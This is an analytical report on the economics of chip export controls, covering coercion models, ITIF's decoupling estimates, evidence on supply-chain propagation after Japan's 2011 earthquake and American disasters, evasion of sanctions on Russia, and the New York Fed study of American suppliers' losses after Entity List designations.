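The models differ in how much time they allow for adjustment. Elliott and Jackson, whose short-run and long-run estimates for a chip shortage differed tenfold, also define a medium run and a very long run. In the medium run, prices move and goods can go to new buyers, but workers stay where they are. Workers can move in the long run, and in the very long run firms can also adopt new methods of production.

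In the medium run, a government can steer scarce chips to the users it cares about most. Suppose a country uses 100 identical chips a year, half in servers worth $1,000 each and half in toys worth $100 each, for a total output of $55,000. If a control removes 20 chips, every user loses a fifth of its chips in the short run, and output falls by $11,000. In the medium run, server makers keep all their chips and toymakers lose 20, so output falls by $2,000. Elliott and Jackson find that the medium-run loss can lie anywhere between the short-run and long-run figures, depending on how much the value of the final products varies.

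A control meant to slow military computing may therefore achieve little, even when the offset share is low, if the target country still has enough chips for military use and gives that use priority over others. AI training is harder to protect this way because it uses a large share of a country's advanced chips.

### Why pressure makes targets leave

The chip-buyer example took the risk of a control as given, but in models of economic coercion a government chooses how much pressure to apply and the target prepares for it. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant country that gains influence over others by threatening to cut off things they cannot easily get elsewhere. Other governments anticipate this and subsidise local producers or restrict imports so that the threat will hurt less. Each gives up some of the gains from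 trade for security. Because none takes account of the effect on the others, the world can end up more fragmented than any of them would want.

How much a target gains by diversifying depends on its starting point. Suppose it buys an input from several suppliers that are fairly easy to swap, with an elasticity of substitution of 3. If it loses a supplier that accounted for a share s of its spending on the input, the input's effective cost rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/2).

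| Share of spending with the supplier that cuts it off | Rise in the cost of the input |
|---|---|
| 90% | 216% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 15% |

A target that cuts its dependence on the dominant supplier from 90 to 75 percent of its purchases more than halves the harm that supplier can do. Cutting it further to 50 percent halves the harm again. The target can therefore escape most of the pressure without becoming self-sufficient, and its first purchases from a mediocre local supplier may be worth making even at a high price. Much of the sender's influence depends on the last few points of market share.

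Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another as the damage it can do to the other for each unit of damage to its own industries. A country is powerful when it can cut off supplies of a cheap domestic product that many valuable products abroad rely on. Their example is China's rare-earth metals and magnets. Two countries can have power over each other through different goods, as the United States did with design software and China did with magnets in 2025. The software firms lost only a few weeks of sales to China, but the episode gave Chinese chip designers a new reason to try local software.

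These models do not show how fast a target can act on its incentives, and controls on equipment are meant to slow that response. But they explain why a threat that a government often repeats, or withdraws and renews, may cause more rewiring than a narrow rule that does not change.

### The economic case for broad controls

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) argues that sufficiently broad controls on chips could raise American income, whereas most economists treat export controls as an economic cost that a country accepts for security. The paper defines sabotage as any measure that lowers foreign productivity, such as denying foreign factories the machines and staff they need.

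The starting point is a standard model of trade in which two countries, Home and Foreign, can each make every good using labour, and each good comes from whichever country makes it more cheaply. If Home makes Foreign slightly worse at producing a good that Foreign exports, Foreign is still the cheaper producer, so Home keeps importing the good, pays more for it and is worse off. If Home makes Foreign so much worse that production moves to Home, demand for Home's workers rises and their wages rise relative to foreign wages. Everything else that Home imports then becomes cheaper relative to Home's wages, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade. But Home now makes the good less efficiently than Foreign used to. The gain exceeds this loss when the two countries' costs were close to begin with.

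For semiconductors, Liu and colleagues treat American and foreign chips as imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 3.22. They put chips at 0.5 percent of spending, with 57 percent of American chip purchases coming from abroad and 9 percent of foreign chip purchases coming from the United States. The remaining unknown is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to changes in relative costs, and they use values of 2 and 4 for it. Their formula gives these changes in American real income.

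| Effect on American chip imports | Trade elasticity of 2 | Trade elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them end | −0.03% | −0.07% |
| All of them end | +0.19% | +0.02% |

With either elasticity, the United States loses income if its chip imports fall only partway. With the lower elasticity, it breaks even when imports have fallen from 57 percent of its chip purchases to about 17 percent. With the higher one, they have to fall to about 2 percent, and even then the gain is close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that, in the higher-elasticity case, a modest improvement in foreign productivity would raise American income more than complete sabotage would.

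A larger problem is that Foreign in this model is the whole world outside the United States. American controls target China, which Liu and colleagues put at 22 percent of the global chip market, and leave Taiwanese and Korean factories free to grow. If Chinese chipmakers lose productivity, much of their production will probably move to those factories instead of American ones, and the effect on the United States will be the one in the top row of the table or close to zero. The model also deals with controls on the means of making chips. A ban on selling finished American chips would reduce demand for American production, whereas the gain in the model comes from an increase in that demand.

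Liu and colleagues also assume that Foreign does not retaliate and that sabotage costs nothing. They leave out learning by doing. Including it could strengthen their case, because a chip factory that loses customers also loses the practice that would have lowered its costs. They do show that a partial control can be worse for the sender than either a complete one or none. The offset share therefore matters for the sender's economy as well as its security.

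### ITIF's simulation of a full break

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses a much simpler calculation and reaches the opposite policy conclusion. It estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing to China, and recommends keeping chip controls to a minimum.

ITIF's calculation starts from 2024, when China bought $151.3 billion of semiconductors and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of them. In a complete break, American firms would lose all of those sales, worth $76.7 billion. ITIF divides the lost sales among types of chip by each type's share of the world market. Within each type, it divides them among the other countries in proportion to their market shares.

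| Firms from | Gain across all chips | of which logic | of which memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6bn | $2.3bn | $16.1bn |
| European Union | $15.3bn | $6.8bn | $0.1bn |
| Taiwan | $14.1bn | $8.3bn | $1.1bn |
| Japan | $12.3bn | $3.0bn | $1.9bn |
| Mainland China | $9.1bn | $3.8bn | $0.8bn |
| Other countries | $5.3bn | $2.3bn | $0.1bn |

Together, the gains equal the American loss because ITIF assumes an offset share of 100 percent: rivals replace every lost dollar in the first year with products that Chinese buyers accept at full value. If the replacements had the same quality as in the invented example, 0.8 for third countries and 0.6 for Chinese firms, the offset share would be 78 percent.

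Quick replacement is plausible for a memory chip or a simple sensor, since Korean and Japanese firms already make close equivalents. It is not plausible for AI accelerators, because Nvidia dominates that market and Europe's position in other logic chips is little evidence that a European firm could take over its orders. *Decoupling Risks* acknowledges that foreign firms would need significant time to match advanced American designs, but the calculation assumes they do so immediately.

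ITIF also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, although BIS has used it since 2020 to stop Taiwanese and Korean firms from filling some of the gaps. The estimate that $67.6 billion goes to firms outside both countries therefore applies to controls that have less reach abroad than the real ones but cover far more goods.

ITIF's estimate of the loss to American firms may also be too high because it treats chips that they cannot sell to China as chips they do not sell at all. Veetil assumes the opposite, that other buyers take all of a sender's output. The actual loss depends on whether the seller has other buyers waiting, which is more likely for AI chips than for commodity chips in a slack market. If foreign firms divert output to China, some of their existing customers might also turn to American suppliers.

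ITIF estimates the further damage by applying fixed ratios to the lost revenue. American chipmakers spend 17.7 percent of revenue on research and development, so a loss of $77 billion in sales means about $14 billion less research and development. The same method gives over 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry and, at 5.7 outside jobs for each one inside, almost 500,000 fewer elsewhere. In a milder case meant to represent the Entity List, American firms lose $7.7 billion in sales. ITIF gets this figure by assuming that listings cost them 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, not from data on the listed firms' purchases.

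The projections for later years assume that the first year's losses grow at the past growth rate of American sales in China. The yearly loss reaches $83.6 billion after five years and $91.1 billion after ten, while Chinese firms' gain rises only from $9.1 billion to $10.8 billion. ITIF argues that lost research would let rivals catch up, but its calculation leaves out this effect and so may understate the growth of Chinese suppliers. The baseline is also odd, because the five-year figures imply that American firms' share of the Chinese market would fall from 51 to about 31 percent even without decoupling.

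The $77 billion is a fair measure of how much American business is at stake in China, but it does not reliably predict what any particular control would cost. The argument that lower sales mean less research does not depend on the exact figure. It applies most strongly to controls on ordinary chips, because the target can easily replace them and so loses little in return for the sender's lost sales.

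### Rewiring one firm at a time

Market shares hide which firm would replace which. Karbevska, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network*, simulate the replacement link by link. Their data cover the supply chains of electric vehicles, with 18,833 firms in 149 countries and 56,339 links between them. They sort the products into 1,102 categories with the help of language models, and then apply three rules to the firms in a chosen group of countries:

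- **Country plus one.** A firm that buys a product from China, or from a wider set of countries that the United States regards as high-risk, adds a supplier from outside.
- **Friendshoring.** A firm replaces suppliers from outside its group with suppliers inside it.
- **Reshoring.** A firm replaces foreign suppliers with suppliers in its own country.

The program looks for any permitted firm that makes the same category of product. If it finds none, it marks the product as irreplaceable. A firm drops an old supplier only if it can replace everything it buys from that supplier. Karbevska and colleagues repeat the exercise for groups based on continents and on the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, and average five runs of each.

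| Rule | Irreplaceable products, fewest to most across groups |
|---|---|
| Country plus one | 12 to 22 |
| Friendshoring | 256 to 552 |
| Reshoring | 676 to 840 |

Finding one extra source outside China is nearly always possible in these data. Relying only on suppliers in a friendly group is much harder, and relying only on domestic suppliers fails for hundreds of products, many of them metals and minerals. Friendshoring among the 19 lowest-risk countries, which include the United States, leaves 367 products without a source, and adding 107 medium-risk countries reduces this to 256. Likewise, each country that stays out of an export control gives the target another place to look for sellers.

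Friendshoring also made the network more international, which Karbevska and colleagues had not expected. When the 19 low-risk countries adopted it, the average number of foreign links per firm across the whole network rose from 1.87 to 2.49. A firm often needs several new suppliers to replace one with a wide range of products, and it keeps the old one if even one product is still missing. If chip buyers behaved the same way, a control would leave them with more suppliers to manage and BIS with more routes to watch.

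Under reshoring, the strictest rule, 378 of the 2,111 Chinese firms in the data need at least one product they cannot get at home, compared with 460 of the 1,322 American firms. This suggests that Chinese carmakers and their suppliers are already closer to self-sufficiency than American ones, though this is an industry where China is strong.

The result does not carry over to advanced chips, because the simulation treats any firm that makes the right category of product as a perfect substitute, with unlimited capacity and the same price and quality. Some of the categories are whole industries, so a leading-edge processor and a six-cent power chip could count as the same product. A product counts as replaceable if another seller exists, even if that seller could not match the original supplier on quantity, quality, cost and time, so the simulation counts too few products as irreplaceable.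 Missing data have the opposite effect, because a supplier left out of the databases cannot serve as a replacement. For chips, the first error is probably much larger, since the industry has few makers at its most advanced stages and the differences between their products are the reason for the controls.

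## Evidence from earthquakes, wars and other sanctions

Economists have to assume how easily a firm can replace a supplier when they run a simulation, but they can measure it after a natural disaster. An earthquake hits firms regardless of how well they are doing, so if their customers and suppliers then fall behind similar firms elsewhere, the supply chain is the likely cause. Economists can also trace a disaster's effects beyond direct customers and suppliers, which they can seldom do for chip controls.

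### Japan's 2011 earthquake, link by link

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeast Japan caused a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points in the next fiscal year, which by itself would have lowered national growth by 0.1 point, but national growth fell by 0.4 points.

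Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) examined whether supply chains explained the rest of the loss. They used lists of suppliers and customers that a credit-reporting agency collects from about half of Japan's firms. They identified 20,861 firms with head offices in the disaster area and counted how many links separated every other firm from them. They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms, and treated firms at least five links from the disaster area as unaffected. To keep damaged roads and railways from distorting the results, they left out all other firms in the four prefectures.

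In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at direct customers of disaster-area firms than at the distant firms, and 2.8 points lower at customers' customers. It was 3.1 points lower at direct suppliers and 2.1 points lower at suppliers' suppliers. Even at the fourth link, it was 2.1 points lower for customers and 1.0 point lower for suppliers.

Carvalho and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was power cuts, but losses were about the same in western Japan, which kept its electricity supply because its grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and the two can exchange little power. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the real links between firms with random ones. It was smaller among firms with a single plant, which could not have had a second one in the disaster area. In that group, direct customers and customers'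 customers both lost 2.3 points.

These are losses for a typical firm at each distance. The share of the total that falls on second-degree firms also depends on how many firms there are at each distance. An earlier version of the study, *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and Saito, 2014), gives these counts for a narrower disaster area, the land that the tsunami flooded. The later version has loss estimates for the same area. Multiplying the number of firms by the average loss gives a rough total for each distance.

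| Links from the flooded area | Firms on the customer side | Points of growth lost | Share of loss | Firms on the supplier side | Points of growth lost | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,837 | 4.2 | 2% | 8,686 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 226,736 | 2.6 | 36% | 211,478 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 3 | 445,479 | 2.3 | 62% | 335,287 | 1.4 | 52% |

On the customer side, for example, the second link contributes 226,736 × 2.6, or about 590,000, of the 1,655,000 total. The table leaves out firms at the fourth link because the 2014 version does not count them. Including them would lower the second-degree shares.

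The shares look far larger than the theoretical limit of one quarter for lost orders, mainly because the calculation gives every firm equal weight regardless of size. A firm with thousands of partners is much more likely to have one in the flooded area, so first-degree firms are probably larger than second-degree ones. If they were about 15 times as large on average, the first and second links would have lost equal amounts of money. The data show who trades with whom but not how much, so the share in yen is unknown.

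Firm size probably does not explain all of the loss among second-degree suppliers. There were 24 times as many of them as first-degree suppliers. If first-degree suppliers had passed on half their losses and all firms were the same size, each second-degree supplier would have lost less than 0.1 point of growth, not the measured 1.9. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect other differences between well-connected firms and the isolated ones in the comparison group, although the test with random links found no sign of this. A slow decline in losses from one link to the next is more plausible on the customer side, because a missing essential input can do as much proportional harm at the second link as at the first.

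Carvalho and colleagues also used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without any trade between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the modeled loss is 0.21 points, so those links account for 55 percent of the damage. The model does not divide this share between first- and second-degree partners.

An input-output study by Tokui and colleagues, which the 2014 paper summarises, comes closer to doing so. When the researchers assumed that firms could not substitute at all, they estimated the direct loss at 0.11 percent of GDP, the loss from the first round of propagation at 0.26 percent and the loss from all propagation at 1.35 percent. On these estimates, between 73 and 81 percent of the total arises beyond the first link, depending on whether each figure includes the one before. When they allowed buyers to switch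 to suppliers in other regions, the losses shrank to a fifth of their original size. Most of the second-degree damage in this kind of calculation therefore depends on the assumption that buyers cannot switch suppliers.

The two versions of the Japanese study also show that the choice of comparison group matters. In the 2014 version, Carvalho and colleagues first compared direct partners of flooded firms with all firms that had no direct link, and found no statistically significant loss at direct customers. That comparison group included many customers' customers, which were losing sales too. Under the later estimates, comparing first-degree customers with second-degree ones would give a gap of 1.6 points instead of 4.2. Studies of chip controls will also understate the first-degree effect if they treat second-degree partners as unaffected.

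### American disasters and inputs that are hard to replace

A single earthquake cannot show which kinds of supplier matter most, so Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. American accounting rules require listed companies to name any customer that provides more than 10 percent of their sales, which allowed the researchers to link 4,686 suppliers to 2,051 customers. They excluded pairs whose head offices were within 300 miles of each other, so that one disaster would rarely strike both.

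Suppliers in the affected counties lost 3 to 5 points of sales growth for about three quarters. Their customers lost 2 to 3 points, mostly three to five quarters after the disaster. The delay is consistent with customers using up their stocks first. Sales did not rebound above their earlier path, which suggests that customers had lost the sales for good.

These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. Yet for every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. Under Cobb-Douglas production, the dollar loss would have stayed about the same from one link to the next.

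Barrot and Sauvagnat also measured the effect on share prices. Over the 51 trading days around a disaster, the shares of the suppliers it hit fell by 2.5 percent and those of their customers by 1.1 percent, beyond what general market movements explain.

The harm came mainly from suppliers of specific inputs, those made for a particular use or buyer or otherwise hard to get elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat had no direct measure of specificity, so they used three indirect ones.

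| A supplier counts as specific if | Customer's loss when a specific supplier is struck | Customer's loss when another supplier is struck |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry sells differentiated goods, not standard ones | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends a high share of sales on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| It has issued many patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

The disasters did not damage specific suppliers more than others, so the difference comes from how well customers could replace them. All three measures would clearly classify designers of advanced chips as specific suppliers.

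Barrot and Sauvagnat also found that the customer's other suppliers, two links from the disaster, lost 3.8 points of sales growth, though in principle they could have gained by selling the customer a substitute for the missing input. The loss was concentrated in cases where the disaster had struck a supplier of specific inputs, and it appeared only while the firms were trading with each other.

A proportional cut in orders cannot explain why this loss is larger than the customer's own. If a customer that buys a fifth of a supplier's output sells 3 percent less, a proportional cut would lower the supplier's sales by about 0.6 percent. Customers may have cut orders by more than their sales fell while they ran down stocks. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 6 points, so it is good evidence that the other suppliers were hurt but weaker evidence that they were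 hurt more than the customer.

The paper does not value the other suppliers' losses in dollars, so the second-degree share of the total loss cannot be calculated from it. The accounting disclosures recorded hardly any cases of customers' customers, so the researchers used a second set of supplier links for them and found a loss too small to distinguish from zero. This does not contradict the Japanese result, but it means the evidence that losses spread far along the customer side comes from one disaster.

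### How quickly firms find another source

Very short-run evidence comes from the American factories of Japanese companies, which lost parts from Japan after the earthquake. Carvalho and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar found a sharp drop in these factories' output within months. The study put the elasticity of substitution between purchased inputs and a combination of labour and capital at around 0.03, with a range of 0.03 to 0.67. At 0.03, a factory can hardly use more labour or machinery to make up for missing parts. The study covers only the link from the Japanese parent to the American factory, so it doesn't measure second-degree effects.

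Elasticities between different purchased inputs are higher, and they rise with time. Carvalho and colleagues estimate 1.18 over a year and compare this with estimates by Boehm and colleagues over a quarter and by Peter and Ruane over seven years. The last column below shows the results of putting these values into the formula used earlier, for a firm that loses four-fifths of its supply of an input worth 5 percent of its output.

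| Time allowed | Firms studied | Elasticity between inputs | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | American factories of Japanese companies | 0.20 to 0.62 | 58% to 12% |
| A year | Firms across Japan | 1.18 | 7% |
| Seven years | Indian factories | 4.7 to 8 | 4% to 5% |

The comparison is loose, because the studies group inputs differently. An average also hides the cases that matter most. Carvalho and colleagues point out that their model treats every supplier as equally replaceable, whereas real firms can easily do without some suppliers but cannot do without a few. The most discussed plant after the earthquake was the Naka chip factory of Renesas, a company that made 40 percent of the world's microcontrollers for cars. The plant's closure disrupted carmakers well beyond Japan. An elasticity of 1.18 for Japanese firms as a whole would badly understate that disruption.

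The 2014 paper reports a survey of how firms in the earthquake region responded to broken supply chains. About 27 percent searched for a new trading partner, and 30.5 percent did more business with existing partners. About 17.5 percent cut or stopped production, 12 percent reduced their stocks, and 31.8 percent did none of these things. Carvalho and colleagues also found that firms with partners in the flooded area were more likely to start new trading relationships afterwards.

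Some of this rewiring outlasted the disaster. Enei Casting, a firm in the evacuation zone around the nuclear plant, had lost 40 percent of its customers when it reopened in July 2012 after about 16 months. An American chip company that regains its licence to sell to a Chinese customer after a similar gap could face the same problem, because the customer may have designed its products around another chip by then.

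### Restricted goods for Russia after 2022

Disasters don't give anyone a reason to evade rules, so the closest parallel to chip controls for studying evasion is the set of export restrictions that the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others placed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Like the foreign direct product rule for chips, these restrictions cover goods made in other countries with the sanctioning countries' technology or with enough of their parts. Many governments declined to join.

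Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, compared restricted with unrestricted products in customs and shipping records from four such countries: India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico. They found that companies from the sanctioning countries largely obeyed the rules even there. Their local subsidiaries cut exports of restricted products to Russia by 34 percent more than exports of other products. Domestic firms increased theirs by 36 percent, which more than made up for the subsidiaries' cuts.

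Some products may be on the restricted list because Russia's army needs them, and Russian demand for those would have risen anyway. To deal with this, Li and colleagues used an older list of products that were already restricted for Iran, North Korea and a few other countries before the war, and the results held.

Diversion accounts for 69 percent of the growth in domestic firms' restricted exports. These firms bought restricted products from the sanctioning countries and sold the same kinds of product to Russia in the same quarter. Even the multinationals' record is mixed, because they sold more of these goods to countries close to Russia, and the goods may have reached Russia from there.

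Domestic firms that sold a large share of their exports to sanctioning countries cut restricted sales to Russia, probably because those countries could freeze their revenue or shut them out of the market. But firms that bought a lot from sanctioning countries sold more to Russia. On paper they were the most exposed to the rules, but they could set up a separate company to import and re-export the goods, and the authorities had penalised few such companies.

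The trade figures allow a rough calculation of the offset share. After the invasion, the sanctioning countries' exports to Russia fell by 80 percent for restricted products and 40 percent for others. Exports from the remaining countries rose by 40 percent for restricted products and fell by 20 percent for others. Suppose that, without the rules, restricted trade would have changed by the same percentages as unrestricted trade, and that Russia bought 100 units of restricted goods before the war.

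| Bought from sanctioning countries before the war | Lost because of the rules | Gained from other countries | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 75 of 100 | 30 | 15 | 50% |

In the first row, for example, sales from the sanctioning countries fell from 60 to 12. They would otherwise have fallen to 36, so the loss is 24. Li and colleagues report that Russia's total imports of restricted products did not fall much relative to other products, which suggests an offset share near the top of this range. Quantities moved much as values did, so higher prices do not explain the result. But neither measure adjusts for quality, so the true share may be lower.

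Li and colleagues estimate that Russia's imports of restricted products would fall by 76 percent if domestic firms and multinationals from non-sanctioning countries complied as fully as those from sanctioning countries. The study covers the firms that sell to Russia but not their suppliers, so it does not measure how effects vary with distance in the supply network.

### What carries over to chips

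Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest on VoxEU that their results probably apply to other shocks to a single firm, such as strikes. Export controls resemble disasters less than strikes do. A disaster stops a factory, so all of its customers lose their supply, whereas a control leaves the chip supplier's factory running and cuts off only the target, so the other customers may even get more chips. The disaster results therefore don't help predict the effect on the scanner maker in the earlier example, which buys from the same chip supplier as the listed server maker, but they are more useful for the other firms.

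| Firm in the example | Closest counterpart in the disaster studies | Counterpart's loss of sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker (the target) | Customer of a struck supplier of specific inputs | 4 to 5 points |
| Parts supplier | Another supplier of a struck supplier's customer | 3.8 points |
| Chip supplier | Direct supplier of a disaster-area firm | 3.1 points |
| Copper-foil maker | Supplier's supplier of a disaster-area firm | 2.1 points |

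In the American study, Barrot and Sauvagnat counted links from the supplier that the disaster struck, so the parts supplier was a second-degree partner. Counted from the listed firm, it is a first-degree partner. Their strongest second-degree result is therefore evidence that a listing will harm the target's other direct suppliers, even if they sell it nothing restricted.

The sizes in the table are not forecasts, because most disasters reduce the affected firms' growth by a few percentage points, while a listing can cut off nearly all of a firm's supply of an input. The chip supplier's figure is the least reliable guide, because a supplier with other buyers waiting may lose nothing.

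Chinese chip buyers have also had years of warning in which to stock up, unlike firms hit by an earthquake. Even without warning, American customers took about nine months to feel the loss of a supplier, so a study that follows a listed firm for a year may end before the firm has used up its stock.

A control also lasts longer than a disaster. A buyer that expects its supplier back in a few months may wait, but a firm cut off by a control has a strong reason to find a permanent replacement, so the low quarterly elasticities should overstate the lasting harm. However, the firms in those studies could buy from anyone in the world and build new capacity. A Chinese buyer of advanced chips faces restrictions on both, so its elasticity may stay near the quarterly values for years. For older chips, which many firms can make, the one-year or seven-year values are a better guide.

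The Russian evidence applies best to firms that trade in finished chips. The few manufacturers of the most advanced chips earn much of their revenue from American customers, and Li and colleagues find that such dependence makes firms comply. A trader that buys and resells a few servers has no such revenue to protect.

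## Firm-level studies of American and Japanese suppliers

Researchers can use listings to measure suppliers' losses directly instead of using an earthquake as a stand-in. Most of these studies cover first-degree partners, but one also estimates how many non-listed Chinese customers American suppliers gave up.

### How the New York Fed study works

Crosignani and colleagues carried out the broadest study, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in 2024 and revised in February 2025. They collected all 732 Chinese entities on the BIS Entity List, the Military End User List, and the milder Unverified List, which covers buyers whose use of American goods BIS could not check. Of these entities, 497 were companies and 235 were universities or research institutes.

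The researchers looked for these entities in FactSet Revere, a database of supplier and customer relationships gathered from company filings, websites, press releases and news reports. Only 92 of the 732 had usable suppliers. Those 92 had 358 suppliers, of which 176 were selling to the target around the time of the listing. The results therefore describe fairly large firms that disclose their business partners, and mostly leave out small suppliers and suppliers of obscure targets.

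Crosignani and colleagues compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a listed entity. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after. BIS added names over many years, so an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation could use firms hit by an early listing as the benchmark for firms hit later. They avoided this by making a separate comparison for each round of listings, using only firms that no listing had yet affected as the benchmark. The two groups were on similar paths before the listings.

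The way Crosignani and colleagues selected suppliers for their yearly comparisons probably makes the measured losses somewhat larger. BIS often lists a parent company and adds its subsidiaries later, and they kept a supplier only if its shares had fallen more at the first of these listings than at any later one. This removed 17 of 156 suppliers, which were probably among the least affected. They report that the results are similar but noisier when they include all 156.

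### Share prices, revenue and jobs

Crosignani and colleagues used prices from 150 to 50 trading days before BIS announced a listing to estimate how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market. They then measured the abnormal return, which is the departure from that pattern. Over the 20 days after an announcement, suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the pattern, mostly in the first few days.

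Two other studies estimated similar falls, of 2.2 percent in *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen, 2021) and 2.9 percent in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster. The three studies examine many of the same listings, and probably many of the same suppliers, so they confirm the calculation more than they add independent evidence.

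Share-price reactions varied widely, and in more than a quarter of the 250 cases that Crosignani and colleagues examined, the supplier's shares rose relative to the market. The average loss of $857 million per supplier depends heavily on a few very large companies. A supplier worth $2 billion would lose only $50 million if its shares fell by 2.5 percent. The researchers multiplied the average by 156 suppliers to get a total loss of $130 billion across listings from 2010 to 2022.

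This total measures what investors expected to lose, which may differ from the value of the lost sales. When BIS listed Huawei, investors could reasonably expect more listings, and the fall in share prices would reflect that fear too. Investors may also have overestimated or underestimated the losses, and a window of 20 trading days does not show whether prices later recovered. Still, Allen found that suppliers with closer ties to the listed firms lost more, which suggests that lost business explains at least part of the fall.

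Company accounts also show that, after a listing, affected suppliers' revenue was about 8 percent lower than that of comparable firms, and they employed nearly 7 percent fewer people. Operating profit fell by an amount equal to 1.6 percent of total assets, or a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent the suppliers less on fixed terms, charged them more and required repayment sooner. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the controls did not much change the firms' long-term prospects. They do not report research spending, so the study does not test ITIF's argument that lost sales lead to less research.

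The suppliers did not find new customers to replace the lost ones, at least within three years. Their number of American customers did not rise, and neither did the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries. These measures count relationships, so they would miss a supplier that sold more to its existing customers. The fall in revenue suggests that few suppliers made up the whole loss this way.

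The total number of customers fell by about 13 percent at affected suppliers, but Chinese firms made up only 9 percent of an average supplier's customers beforehand, so losing all of them would not fully explain the fall. Either the true fall was smaller, which is possible because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 24 percent, or these suppliers were also losing customers elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the listings. In the second case, some of the lost revenue may not be due to the listings either.

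Researchers and policymakers disagree about what these losses mean. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites his study's results to argue that controls harm the firms whose technology they protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that controls reduce American firms' sales, but think the better measure is how those firms stand relative to foreign competitors. On their view, a lost sale to Huawei does little harm if no foreign rival makes the sale instead. The share-price estimates cannot settle this because they do not measure how much of the lost business went to rivals. They also cover only direct suppliers, not the losses of the firms that supply them.

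### Chinese customers that BIS had not listed

Crosignani and colleagues could not directly estimate how much more often suppliers dropped listed customers, because the comparison firms had no listed customers. Instead, they measured the change in relationships ended with all Chinese customers, then repeated the calculation without the listed ones. The rows below show three versions, each comparing suppliers with a more similar group of firms than the last.

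| Comparison firms share the supplier's | Relationships ended, all Chinese customers | Relationships ended, non-listed customers only | New Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | +77% | +45% | −38% |
| Industry and size | +80% | +50% | −41% |
| Industry, size and number of customers | +101% | +75% | −38% |

The last column differs from the published figure, a 60 to 68 percent fall in new relationships, which Crosignani and colleagues report and Liberty Street Economics repeats. They estimate a number b, and the count of new customers is multiplied by e^b. In the second row, b is −0.523, and e^(−0.523) is 0.59, a fall of 41 percent. The published figure seems to come from leaving out the minus sign.

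A supplier has far more non-listed customers than listed ones, so percentages alone do not show how its losses divide between the two groups, but the study's averages allow a rough calculation. Affected suppliers ended an average of 0.60 relationships with Chinese customers per year, 0.50 of them with non-listed firms, and started 1.22 new ones. If half of these yearly records come from after the listing, the estimates in the second row imply the following numbers.

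| Per supplier per year | Without a listing | After a listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships ended with listed customers | 0.03 | 0.16 | +0.14 |
| Relationships ended with non-listed Chinese customers | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| New Chinese customers | 1.53 | 0.91 | −0.62 |

A listed customer became several times more likely to lose its supplier. The increase for each non-listed customer was modest, but there were so many of them that they account for about three-fifths of the additional relationships that ended. When new relationships that never began are included, roughly six-sevenths of the lost relationships were with firms that BIS had not listed. This share counts customers rather than sales, and a listed customer like Huawei probably buys much more than a typical Chinese customer, so the non-listed share of lost sales could be far smaller.

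It is fairly safe to say that American suppliers took on fewer Chinese customers after a listing, since the 95 percent range for new customers, a fall of between 20 and 56 percent, excludes zero. They probably also ended more relationships with non-listed Chinese customers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 95 percent range for those endings, in the second row of the first table, runs from a 6 percent fall to a 142 percent rise.

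Crosignani and colleagues favour two explanations, fear of illegal re-export and fear of further controls, but others would also fit these numbers.

Checking customers may have become too expensive. Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls Survey Shows* (2025) describes a survey in which 62 percent of responding companies called checks on Chinese partners their main difficulty in complying with export controls. China's anti-espionage rules make these checks harder by restricting what customers may reveal. A supplier might then give up a small, legal customer because the sale would not cover the cost of the paperwork.

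The Chinese customers may also have been the ones to leave. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, told BIS that a broader listing rule would reinforce Chinese buyers' view that American suppliers are unreliable (USCBC 2025). In its survey, 56 percent of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls. The council wants looser rules, and the survey took place after the country-wide chip controls, so it is weak evidence about earlier listings. But it fits the theory that firms pay more for a supplier that is less likely to cut them off.

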